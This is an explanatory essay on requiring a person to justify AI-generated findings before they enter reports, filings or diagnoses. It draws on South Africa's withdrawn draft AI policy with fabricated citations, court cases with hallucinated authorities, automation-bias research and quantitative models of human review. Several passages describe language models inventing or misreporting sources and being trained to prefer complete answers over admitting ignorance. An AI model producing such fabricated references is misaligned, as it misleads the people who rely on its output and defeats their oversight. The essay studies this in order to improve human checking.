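# Requiring a person to justify AI-generated findings before they enter finished work

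## What a justification requirement asks for

Many organisations let their staff use AI systems for research, analysis, drafting and programming, and hold a named person responsible for the result. A justification requirement is one way to do this. It allows an AI finding into a work product only if the responsible person can give their own reasons for the finding. An AI finding is a claim, interpretation, recommendation or piece of code that an AI system produced, and a work product is a report, court filing, diagnosis or other finished item that people rely on. The requirement can settle who answers for the work and can also make the work more accurate. Naming someone is nearly enough to settle who answers for it, but any gain in accuracy depends on what that person did before putting their name on it.

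A case from South Africa illustrates the gap. On 10 April 2026 the country's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because journalists had found works in its reference list that do not exist. For News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), reporters checked the 67 references in journal issues and on Google Scholar, and wrote to editors. They found no trace of a journal named *AI Policy Journal*. The *South African Journal of Philosophy* does exist, but its managing editor told them it had never published the cited article, nor anything by anyone with the first listed author's surname. At least six references were fictitious, but the reporters could not determine the exact number.

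The department at first spoke of "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. But Malatsi called the failure "not a mere technical issue" in a statement carried by the government's news agency, SAnews, in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, and he promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. By mid-June, the department had suspended two officials as a precaution and was still investigating, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

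The minister had the stronger case in that disagreement. Daily Maverick's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* (2026) reports that the drafters based their categories of high-risk AI partly on a 2024 article attributed to "Müller Schmidt" in a real European law journal, and that no such article exists. The categories may still be sensible, since the drafters modelled them loosely on the European Union's AI Act. But readers had nowhere to look for the evidence behind them.

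Looking up each reference would have exposed the problem, and at five minutes each, all 67 would have taken less than six hours. Cabinet had approved the draft for publication, and Malatsi told Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that his side had given "very, very robust" feedback from the first version onwards. But his side had not checked the bibliography, according to the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* reports that Jeanette Morwane, the official in charge of the redraft, has since said a drafting team from several government bodies will prevent a repeat, but more drafters will help only if one of them has the job of opening the sources.

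### Five demands

Organisations that want a person to vouch for AI-assisted work ask for quite different things. Suppose an analyst at a broadband company has to explain why customers cancel. She gives an AI system the company's exit survey, and it returns the finding "customers leave mainly because of price". As evidence, it cites the 62% of departing customers who chose price in the survey and an industry study that reached the same result. She wants to include this finding in a report for management.

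If the company requires only disclosure, she can add a line saying that she used AI without having read the survey or even thought about the finding. Some disclosures tell readers more than others. In *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety*, published in Times Higher Education, an academic complains that the standard sentence about "language editing" rarely tells readers anything meaningful. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals in the mathematical sciences should require detailed statements. He opens with one of his own, which says that he used a named model to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help generate the bibliography, and that he wrote all the prose himself. A sceptical reader of that statement knows to start with the bibliography, but still has to do the checking.

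Sign-off adds a formal statement that she has reviewed the report and accepts it, much as some courts require lawyers to certify their filings. Management then knows whom to call if the claim turns out to be false. But her signature looks the same whether she spent a day on the review or only glanced at the report. Rubber-stamping is approval without any examination that could have led to rejection.

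To verify the findings, she has to look outside the AI system. She opens the survey file and counts the answers herself, then searches for the industry study in the publisher's catalogue. Asking the same system whether the study is real would not count, since its output is what she is checking. Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped News24 with the South African references, ran three of them through an AI tool only after searching for them himself.

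A justification requirement proper makes her write, in her own words, why the evidence supports the claim. To defend the word "mainly", she has to explain why price matters more than, say, outages or poor service, and she will probably notice that she knows nothing about the customers who stayed. However, she can reword the AI system's explanation, and a manager who sees only the finished paragraph may not be able to tell.

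Finally, she has to answer questions without going back to the AI. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, expects this of people who contribute code. A colleague might ask her whether the survey reached customers who cancelled by telephone, or what result would have changed her mind. Someone who is only repeating the AI's wording can seldom answer more than two such questions. This check takes the time of a second person who knows enough to ask good questions.

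Each of these demands requires the analyst to understand more than the one before, but she can meet a later one without meeting the earlier ones. She could defend the price claim fluently without discovering that the industry study doesn't exist. A company that wants analysts to understand their findings and check the sources has to ask for each explicitly.

### Three kinds of error

How much each demand achieves depends on what is wrong with the finding. The source may be fabricated, the AI system may have misreported a real source, or the conclusion may not follow even though the source is sound and accurately reported.

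A lecturer in cyber law, writing in allAfrica's *South Africa's AI Policy Cited Fake Research, Created By AI*, distinguishes fabricated references to journals that do not exist from those to articles that real journals never published. The second kind is harder to spot because a familiar journal title reassures a reviewer who is skimming. In Bizcommunity's *Navigating the jagged frontier* (2026), Ashlin Perumall, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains that language models produce such references readily because they learn the format of a citation separately from the work it points to. The training data hold enough traces of a leading judgment for the model to reconstruct the reference correctly, but for an obscure article the model fills the gap with something plausible, and later training rewards a complete answer over an admission of ignorance. If he is right, fabrications are most common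 in the parts of a subject where the reviewer is least likely to know the literature.

Looking up a citation can miss an error if the check is shallow. In August 2026 Menzi Fakude, a commissioner at South Africa's labour arbitration body, allowed six former Post Office workers to pursue dismissal claims, relying on what he took to be a decisive judgment. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that the Labour Court could find no such case. The citation he gave belonged to a judgment about immigration and spousal visas, so anyone who confirmed only that the citation number existed would have missed the error. The judge, Sean Snyman, inferred that Fakude had used AI, and said any arbitrator who does so must verify that the judgment exists, then read it and verify that the AI's description of the court's decision is accurate.

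The second duty deals with misreporting, which a search for the title cannot detect. Mondaq's *Ghost Authorities* describes a disciplinary ruling that contained both fictitious and misreported authorities. The chairperson of a municipal hearing cited four authorities in the ruling. Two were fictitious, one was real but materially misrepresented, and one was genuine and accurately described. The Labour Court did not establish whether an AI tool was to blame, and did not need to, because the chairperson had apparently not applied an independent mind to the law, whoever had made the errors.

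In the broadband example, misreporting might involve a survey that let customers tick several reasons. Of the customers surveyed, 62% ticked price, but only 24% named it as their main reason. The analyst would find this out as soon as she opened the file.

Suppose instead that the figure is right and 62% of the customers who left did name price as the main reason. The company then asks the customers who stayed for their chief complaint, and 60% of them also name price. Repeated outages, however, affected 40% of those who left and only 10% of those who stayed. Every number behind the AI finding is correct, but the finding that price drove customers away is still probably wrong, because price complaints were about equally common in both groups. Reading the exit survey more carefully wouldn't reveal this, because the survey doesn't include the customers who stayed.

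| Demand | Fabricated source | Real source, misreported | Sound source, wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No, though it may alert a reader | No | No |
| Sign-off | Only if the signer chooses to check | Only if the signer chooses to check | Only if the signer chooses to check |
| Verification | Yes, by finding the source | Yes, by reading it | Only if the check extends to the conclusion, for example by a new calculation |
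| Justification in one's own words | Not reliably | Not reliably | Often, because the missing step has to be written down |
| Answering questions without the AI | Only if someone asks to see the source | Only if someone asks what it contains | The best chance, if the questioner knows the subject |

The South African draft needed the kind of justification in the third row. A thoughtful page on why high-risk AI deserves its own category would not have removed the "Müller Schmidt" article from the list.

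### Automation bias and reliance

People who could check findings often do not. One reason, according to research on automation, is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output. The brief gives the example of the British Post Office scandal, in which 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted because users of a faulty accounting system (not an AI system) trusted its figures against substantial evidence. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The brief's example is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver was watching a film when the software failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky.

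The analyst commits the first error if she copies the price claim into her report. She commits the second if she never thinks about outages because the AI summary did not mention them. A justification requirement mainly addresses the first error, because it applies to findings that someone proposes to include. Nobody has to justify leaving out a finding that the system never produced, though a good questioner can partly fill that gap.

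Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Distrust can cause the opposite error, underreliance, which means rejecting output that is right. Discernment is the ability to accept correct findings more often than incorrect ones. It is close to what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls appropriate reliance, which means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly.

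A rule can reduce overreliance without improving discernment. Suppose a trusting analyst reviews 100 AI findings, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. She accepts 95% of the correct findings and 80% of the wrong ones. She therefore makes 80 right decisions, accepting 76 correct findings and rejecting 4 wrong ones. Her employer then introduces a burdensome rule, and she grows wary of every finding. She now accepts 70% of the correct findings and 55% of the wrong ones. Her overreliance, measured by the share of wrong findings she accepts, has fallen by 25 percentage points, but she makes only 65 right decisions, accepting 56 correct findings and rejecting 9 wrong ones. The gap between her two acceptance rates is still 15 points, so she is no better at telling correct findings from wrong ones.

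In general, let *p* be the share of AI findings that are correct, *a* the share of correct findings she accepts, and *b* the share of wrong findings she accepts. Her share of right decisions is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

Overreliance is *b*, and underreliance is 1 − *a*. When *p* is 0.8, a one-point drop in *a* cancels the benefit of a four-point drop in *b*, so the better the AI system, the more indiscriminate suspicion reduces the number of correct decisions. If the rule had instead taught her to accept 90% of the correct findings and 30% of the wrong ones, she would have decided correctly in 86 cases. This arithmetic treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If a wrong claim in the report does ten times the harm of a missing one, the wary analyst serves her employer better than the trusting one.

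Studies do not always measure both overreliance and underreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance, so at least five reported overreliance without a separate figure for underreliance, though some of these may have captured it through another measure. A person's accuracy alone also does not show whether they judged the system's output, because someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time.

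Agreement with the AI is just as ambiguous. If the analyst already believed that price drives customers away, the AI may have had no influence on her decision to accept the finding. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies had participants answer first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise. One influential way of scoring such experiments counts only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, because an observer can tell only in those cases whether the person switched to the AI's answer and whether switching was right. Offices rarely record what an analyst thought before she saw the AI's answer, so a manager who learns that she accepted nine out of ten findings cannot tell from that whether she checked all of them or none.

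## The arguments for and against making a person give reasons

A manager who cannot tell whether an analyst checked anything may still want the analyst's name on the report so that someone has to answer for it. That reason would hold even if the name did not make the report more accurate. Other arguments for requiring a justification depend on it reducing mistakes, which some critics dispute.

### Someone has to answer for the work

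When people rely on a piece of work, someone must be able to explain it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. An AI system can generate an explanation on request, but nobody can fine it, dismiss it or hold it to its answer, so a person has to answer for the work. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a critical study of how blame is assigned after accidents, Elish (2019) still thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot hold machines accountable in a way that serves justice.

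This argument supports only making a named person responsible, though. The broadband company could make its head of research answer for every report, or pay for any damage itself, without anyone having to justify the findings. The argument supports requiring reasons only if people need them to answer for a claim. That is plausible if answering for a claim means explaining it. When management asks why the report blamed price, "the AI said so" explains only how the claim got into the report. But if answering means accepting a penalty, the analyst can pay a fine or lose her job without understanding the finding. Critics of new AI rules for courts make the related point that lawyers already answer for whatever they file.

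The anthropologist Elish worries that when a technology fails, the nearest human will be blamed even if they had little power to prevent the failure. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her version, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the designers had not given the control room a direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from another tank that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it.

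She argues that people deserve blame in proportion to the control they had, and that operators of automated systems often have little. A rule that makes the operator answer for everything will therefore often punish the wrong person. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) describes a Detroit case that fits this pattern. Police arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. All three companies behind the system blamed its human operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

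How far this applies to the analyst depends on her working conditions. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, another of Elish's cases, had less than four and a half minutes between the failure of their airspeed sensors and the crash. The analyst, by contrast, can leave a finding out. But if her manager gives her 60 findings at one o'clock and wants the report by five, she has four minutes for each and little real control. Holding her responsible is fair only if she had time to check and the authority to say no. The same applies to the two officials the South African department suspended.

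Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Elish notes that by the time the press reported them, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An organisation can assign responsibility to a person without making them a scapegoat if it finds out who decided what before it names anyone.

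### Reasons that readers can contest

A second argument is that people who receive the work should be able to challenge decisions that affect them. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that they sometimes accept all the facts and dispute only the reasoning. They can do that only if someone tells them what the reasoning was, so the decision-maker owes them reasons. Several philosophers whom Buijsman discusses hold that the decision-maker would owe them reasons even if giving them changed no outcome, because people have a claim to speak up for themselves and to steer their own lives.

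*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) deals with decisions to withdraw treatment that doctors consider pointless. Disputes often arise because it is unclear whether the doctors expect the treatment to fail or the hospital is rationing it. A family might accept the first reason but contest the second, so an accurate AI prognosis would not end the dispute. *“Just” accuracy?* argues similarly for explanations whenever AI helps allocate scarce medical resources.

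One objection is that the reasons people give are often not what moved them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) observes that human experts' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgements, and that we rely on them anyway. This matters less than it seems when the aim is to let readers contest a finding. If an analyst writes that price complaints were more common among customers who left, a reader with the figures can refute the claim if it is wrong, however she came to believe it. But she must then withdraw the finding or defend it properly. If she can replace each refuted reason with a new one from the AI, the reader gains very little.

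How much explanation an organisation owes depends on the reader. A person who has lost a benefit has a strong claim to reasons, while a manager reading an internal report can ask for them or do without. Publishing the AI system's purpose, error rates and known biases would help people challenge its use in general, but not someone who accepts the system and thinks it got her own case wrong.

### Whether reasons expose errors

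Many organisations want a justification requirement chiefly because they hope it will catch mistakes. Writing out every step should reveal a missing one, as it might when an analyst has to defend the word "mainly" in a finding. But this works only if she can recognise a bad step and has some motive to look for one.

Green doubts that people can do what such rules expect of them. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 insist that a human retain discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. His argument runs as follows:

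1. These policies allow governments to use flawed algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. Most evidence suggests that people cannot reliably perform this oversight. They follow bad advice, and when they override the algorithm they often make the decision worse.
3. The policies therefore do not protect anyone from the flaws.
4. They still reassure officials and the public that the algorithms are safe to use.
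5. So they make flawed algorithms look legitimate.

Green's best illustration is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a score predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again. The court relied on judges' discretion to correct the score's errors. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and that if it does change decisions, it needs to be good enough to do so. By relying on discretion, the court avoided asking whether the score was good enough.

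The strength of the second premise depends on what people have to check. Green's examples are mostly predictions and face matches. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, and Green says that assessing such a prediction is harder than making one's own. But looking up a citation is far easier than writing a literature review, and the reviewer of the South African policy needed no special insight to find that a journal did not exist. His argument is therefore strongest for findings that nobody can verify at the time, and weak for those that someone can verify in five minutes. Even for predictions, the evidence is mixed. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of its errors.

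It also matters whether a rule requires reasons for accepting an AI's output or for rejecting it. Some agencies require written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff depart from an algorithm's recommendation, and Green lists this among the measures that researchers have yet to evaluate. Under such a rule, a tired official can save work by agreeing with the algorithm. Requiring people to justify the AI findings they use makes agreement the option that takes effort, so evidence about override rules will not settle whether this requirement works.

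Green would keep human oversight, but he would require the agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with experiments showing that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. This is also a justification requirement, but it falls on the people who chose the system. The broadband company could adopt both requirements. Before making its analysts defend individual findings, management could test whether they can tell good findings from bad ones in a sample with known answers.

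### Keeping the skills that checking requires

Making people give reasons for AI findings should preserve the expertise that organisations will need to check such findings in future. People lose skills they don't use, and writing out reasons exercises the skills used in checking.

The claim about losing skills has good support. Elish cites research showing that skills atrophy when automation takes over, and two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports from Spatola's own research that people came to rely more on assistants that simply gave answers, and then missed even obvious errors when the answers turned bad. He warns of "procedural theater", in which a human is present but no longer exercises judgement.

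It is much less clear whether writing reasons prevents this loss of skill. An analyst who paraphrases the AI's explanation is not practising analysis. If the company wants her to remain good at analysing surveys, it could have her do one analysis in ten without AI and then compare her results with the AI's. That would preserve the skill more directly and show how often she and the AI disagree.

### Accuracy without an explanation

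In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that when doctors use opaque AI systems, demonstrated accuracy can matter more than explanation. In his view, doctors should choose whatever harms patients least, and medicine's knowledge of causes is so incomplete that careful testing is often a better guide to what works than theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody can yet fully explain lithium's effect on mood. London concludes that if an opaque system is more accurate in tests than one doctors can understand, they should generally prefer the opaque one. Chan disagrees with London in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) but considers this the best objection to his own view. London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer recurs,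 until clinical trials showed the theory to be false.

Buijsman replies that patients are affected by the final decision, which a doctor makes with the system's help. Suppose an opaque tool is right in 90 cases out of 100. The doctor cannot judge its output, so she accepts 85% of its diagnoses, whether they are right or wrong. She accepts 76.5 correct ones and rejects 1.5 wrong ones, which makes 78 right decisions. A second tool is right in only 85 cases but shows her evidence she can check. With its help she accepts 95% of the correct diagnoses and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, so she makes about 90 right decisions with the less accurate tool. Buijsman also cites an experiment in which recruiters did worse with the more accurate of two AI systems because they made less effort.

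These numbers are invented, and London has an answer to them. The doctor would also have been right 90 times if she had accepted everything from the opaque tool. The example shows that an opaque tool works badly with a hesitant doctor, and a hospital could fix that by removing the doctor's veto. Buijsman concedes that concern for outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system if it still leads to better results overall.

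He also argues that without the doctor's veto, the ten wrong diagnoses stay wrong, and that it is hard to prevent the next ten if nobody knows why the tool got the first ten wrong. People also have knowledge that the tool lacks. London discusses a model that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The ranking was accurate for past patients because hospitals had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who used it to decide who could do without intensive care would have put patients with asthma in danger, because it reflected their risk of dying when they received that care.

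London's opponents mostly want explanations of how AI systems reach their outputs, whereas a justification requirement makes a person give reasons for a finding. Critics cited by Hatherley and colleagues point out that an account of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is true. A person can also have good reasons for a finding without knowing how the model reached it. Buijsman describes a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests hypotheses and further tests but makes no diagnosis. The doctor then explains her diagnosis using the test results and does not need to mention the AI. The broadband analyst can do the same by treating the AI finding as a lead and reporting the results of her own comparison of customers.

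Some correct findings will still have no explanation. Suppose the AI finds that customers whose bills arrive on a Friday cancel more often, and nobody at the company knows why. A strict requirement would exclude this finding, and the same standard would have stopped doctors from prescribing aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. The remedy is to let a test count as a reason. If the pattern holds in next quarter's data, which the AI has not seen, the analyst can report it and say that the cause is unknown. She can't yet recommend moving everyone's bill to a Tuesday, because the pattern, like the pneumonia ranking, may depend on something else that would not change with the date.

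### The cost in time

A legal commentary published by Mondaq calls human review of each AI output the most expensive, slowest and least scalable form of control. Companies adopt AI largely to save time, and every minute spent on justification reduces that saving. If an analyst needs an hour to produce a finding unaided, and 55 minutes to justify one that the AI produced in five, the company has saved no time. Reading the reasons also takes time, which is a particular burden for software projects that depend on volunteer reviewers.

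Whether the time is well spent depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the chance that a finding is wrong, *d* the chance that giving reasons exposes the error, and *h* the harm that it would otherwise do. On average, the requirement prevents harm worth

*q* × *d* × *h*

per finding. If 5% of findings are wrong, half of the errors come to light, and each would have cost £10,000, this comes to £250, which easily justifies an hour of work at £50. If each error would have cost £1,000, it comes to £25 and the hour is wasted. The calculation leaves out correct findings that the analyst drops because she cannot defend them, and any value the reasons have for readers.

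Few organisations know *q* or *d*. According to the commentary, professions rarely documented their error rates before AI, so nobody can say how often lawyers cited cases they had not fully read. An organisation could estimate *q* by thoroughly checking a random sample of findings, and *d* by planting a few known errors.

### If accuracy stayed the same

Suppose a company applies the requirement to half of its teams for a year, and both halves make the right decision about AI findings equally often. That result would affect some of the arguments much more than others.

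| Argument | If the requirement does not improve accuracy |
|---|---|
| Someone must answer for the work | Survives, but a sign-off would achieve the same for less |
| Readers need reasons they can contest | Survives, and a sign-off would not be enough |
| Giving reasons exposes errors | Fails, unless the errors caught were offset by correct findings lost |
| Giving reasons preserves expertise | Survives only as a bet on better checking later |
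| Green: oversight legitimises flawed systems | Grows stronger, because the reassurance is false |
| Elish: the nearest human takes the blame | Grows stronger, because the rule adds blame without helping anyone avoid mistakes |
| London: accuracy can matter more than explanation | Loses much of its force against the requirement, because reasons cost no accuracy overall |
| The cost in time | Grows stronger, because only responsibility and contestability can justify the expense |
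| Correct findings that nobody can explain are lost | May survive, because an unchanged average can hide such losses |

The last row could matter a great deal to the company. If the requirement led analysts to reject five more wrong findings and five more correct ones, the total would not change, but one of the correct findings they rejected might be the one about the outages.

Green argues that some uses of algorithms would be no less unjust even if an ideal overseer corrected every mistake. Police could still use accurate facial recognition to watch a whole neighbourhood, and critics would find it harder to object once a competent officer had confirmed every match.

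## How a human filter changes the accuracy of what is included

A justification requirement works as a filter. The analyst drops the AI findings she cannot justify and includes the rest in the report. As before, let *p* be the share of AI findings that are correct. Let *s* be the share of correct findings that she includes, and *f* the share of wrong findings that she includes.

Of all the findings, a share *ps* are correct and get through, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and get through. The accuracy of what she includes is therefore

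*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

She also loses some correct findings because she could not defend them. They make up a share *p*(1 − *s*) of the total.

If *s* equals *f*, they cancel out and the accuracy is still *p*. An analyst who drops half of everything because she is in a hurry gives management a report that is half as long but no more accurate.

Suppose the AI produces 1,000 findings and 900 are correct. If the analyst includes 95% of the correct findings and 50% of the wrong ones, her report contains 855 correct findings and 50 wrong ones, so its accuracy is about 94.5%, compared with 90% for the AI's full set. If she includes only 10% of the wrong ones, the accuracy is about 98.8%. In both cases, she leaves out 45 correct findings.

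Before the review, the odds that a finding is correct are *p* to 1 − *p*. The review multiplies these odds by *s*/*f*, which turns 9 to 1 into 17.1 to 1 in the first case and 85.5 to 1 in the second. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, an analyst who already includes nearly all the correct findings can improve the report much further only by lowering *f*, which is hard when the AI writes persuasively and gives her plausible reasons to repeat.

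A report can become more accurate and still be worse because it leaves out correct findings. The burdensome rule that made the trusting analyst wary would have raised her report's accuracy from 82.6% to 83.6%, but it would also have removed 20 of her 76 correct findings. A manager who sees only the finished reports would notice fewer mistakes and might never learn what was missing.

### An experiment with used-car prices

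An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both *s* and *f*. Each of 240 people in Germany and Austria, all of whom had bought or evaluated used cars, judged whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable or too high. Each listing came with advice from an AI model. The researchers selected the listings so that this advice was right 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts.

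The participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. Overrides of correct advice made up 20.8% of all trials, and overrides of incorrect advice 9.7%. They therefore accepted correct advice in 54.2% of trials and incorrect advice in 15.3%, so they accepted about 72% of the correct advice (*s*) and about 61% of the incorrect advice (*f*). If someone had put only the accepted advice into a report, about 78% of it would have been correct, compared with 75% without the filter. The filter would also have discarded 30.5% of the advice, about two thirds of which was correct.

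The participants' own answers were correct in 63.9% of trials, compared with 75% for the AI. Because there were two possible answers, anyone who overrode correct advice gave a wrong answer. An analyst who rejects a correct finding only leaves it out of the report. The same judgements can therefore make decisions worse but a report slightly more accurate.

Mishra and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, a third saw the overall verdict with a short explanation, and the fourth saw everything. The share of correct answers rose from 61.8% in the first group to 66.9% in the fourth. But in every group, 77% to 78% of the accepted advice was correct. The people who saw everything did better because they accepted more advice, and most of the advice was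 right.

When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them to participants raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of incorrect advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. Participants made more correct decisions, but the share of accepted advice that was correct fell from about 77% to 76%. They seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, although the AI was no more likely to be right when its verdicts agreed.

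This experiment tested whether people take advice, not how they filter findings for a report. Participants did not have to justify their answers and never learned whether they were right, and the experiment excluded professional dealers. People who had to defend each verdict in writing might have accepted fewer wrong verdicts, or fewer verdicts of any kind, right or wrong. Most experiments on reliance also leave out experts, since 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

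Experts in one small study were better at telling correct AI output from errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos. Some of the scores had been replaced with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale. The experts flagged 44% of these planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. If every flagged score were excluded, 90% of correct scores and 56% of wrong ones would remain (*s* = 0.90, *f* = 0.56), and a system that was right 75% of the time would yield output that was about 83% correct. However, the experts seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's scores, whether right or wrong. Noticing a doubtful finding improves the report only if the analyst then removes or corrects it.

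### When the filter pays

The earlier calculation of whether a requirement is worth the time left out the correct findings that the analyst drops. To count them as well, let *c* be the harm of including a wrong finding, *v* the value of including a correct one, and *k* the cost of reviewing a finding. Without a filter, a finding is worth *pv* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. With one, it is worth *psv* − (1 − *p*)*fc* − *k*. The filter therefore pays if

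(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*c* > *p*(1 − *s*)*v* + *k*.

The left side is the harm prevented, and the right side is the value of the correct findings she loses plus the cost of her time.

Suppose a wrong finding costs £10,000, a correct one is worth £1,000, and the analyst again includes 95% of correct findings and 50% of wrong ones.

| AI findings that are correct | Accuracy after review | Wrong findings stopped per 1,000 | Correct findings lost per 1,000 | Gain per finding before review costs |
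|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.1% | 125 | 38 | £1,212.50 |
| 90% | 94.5% | 50 | 45 | £455 |
| 95% | 97.3% | 25 | 48 | £202.50 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 5 | 50 | £0.50 |

When 90% of findings are correct, review gains 0.455*v*, or £455, per finding before subtracting its cost. That would pay for nine hours of work at £50 an hour. At 99%, the gain is 0.0005*v*, or 50 pence, enough for 36 seconds. The analyst then discards about ten correct findings for every wrong one she stops, and the value lost nearly equals the harm prevented. If a wrong finding did £100,000 of harm instead, the gain at 99% would be about £450, so review can still be worthwhile when the AI system is very accurate.

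The car buyers' filter would have been a poor choice for many purposes. It stopped 9.7 wrong pieces of advice per 100 but also lost 20.8 correct ones. Even if reviewing took no time or effort, the filter would be worth using only where including a wrong piece of advice does more than about twice as much harm as including a correct one does good.

The review effort *k* depends on the kind of work. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), AI tools can be worth using even with full review when checking takes much less effort than producing the output, as when a system copies details out of documents. They are not worth using when checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision from scratch, as in work that consists mostly of judgement. The analyst can recount the survey answers in minutes, but to check why customers left she may have to repeat most of the analysis.

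### When errors become rare

The table holds *s* and *f* fixed as the AI improves, but people tend to overlook things they rarely encounter. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them. They missed a smaller share when such cells were more common, but raised more false alarms.

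Sorting cell images is very different from checking a citation, but if the pattern carries over, a more accurate AI will raise both *f* and *s* because the analyst will doubt fewer findings, whether correct or wrong. Suppose that at 99% accuracy she includes 99% of the correct findings and 80% of the wrong ones. The gain before review costs is then about £10 per finding, which is more than 50 pence but not enough to cover 15 minutes of her time.

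She may also have good reason to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of overlooking an existing error shrinks exponentially with the time spent. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that escapes costs someone 600 minutes later. Checking pays only if the share of drafts with an error exceeds

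5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft and will overlook about 8.5% of the errors. If only 1% do, she should spend less than a minute on each and will overlook about 85%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Between these two error rates, a better AI system saves her time but does not make the finished work more accurate. Accuracy improves only once errors are so rare that she should stop checking.

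Lijo assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct draft and knows how often the AI is wrong. The second assumption is hard to meet, because to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, she would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. If she thinks a 10% error rate is 1%, she saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the errors she misses turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Someone else may lose that time, in which case her own timesheet will show only the time she saved.

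The number of findings that pass through the filter also matters. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to produce. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications than before. Similarly, an analyst who uses AI to write three reports instead of one could make each report more accurate and still send management more wrong findings in total.

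### Repairs, second reviewers and unequal stakes

The filter model assumes that the analyst either includes a finding or drops it, but she can often correct it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a reviewer who fixes every error she detects, so the final accuracy is 1 − (1 − *p*)*f*. With *p* at 0.90 and *f* at 0.50, this is 95%, slightly more than the 94.5% from dropping findings. The larger benefit is that the report keeps all 1,000 findings instead of 905.

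Repairs take time and can go wrong. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who detects an error has to redo the task. If the analyst repairs the 50 wrong findings she detects but also replaces the 45 correct ones she doubts with wrong ones, only 90.5% of the report is correct, hardly better than with no review. She does better to investigate a finding she cannot justify before replacing it, since it may be correct.

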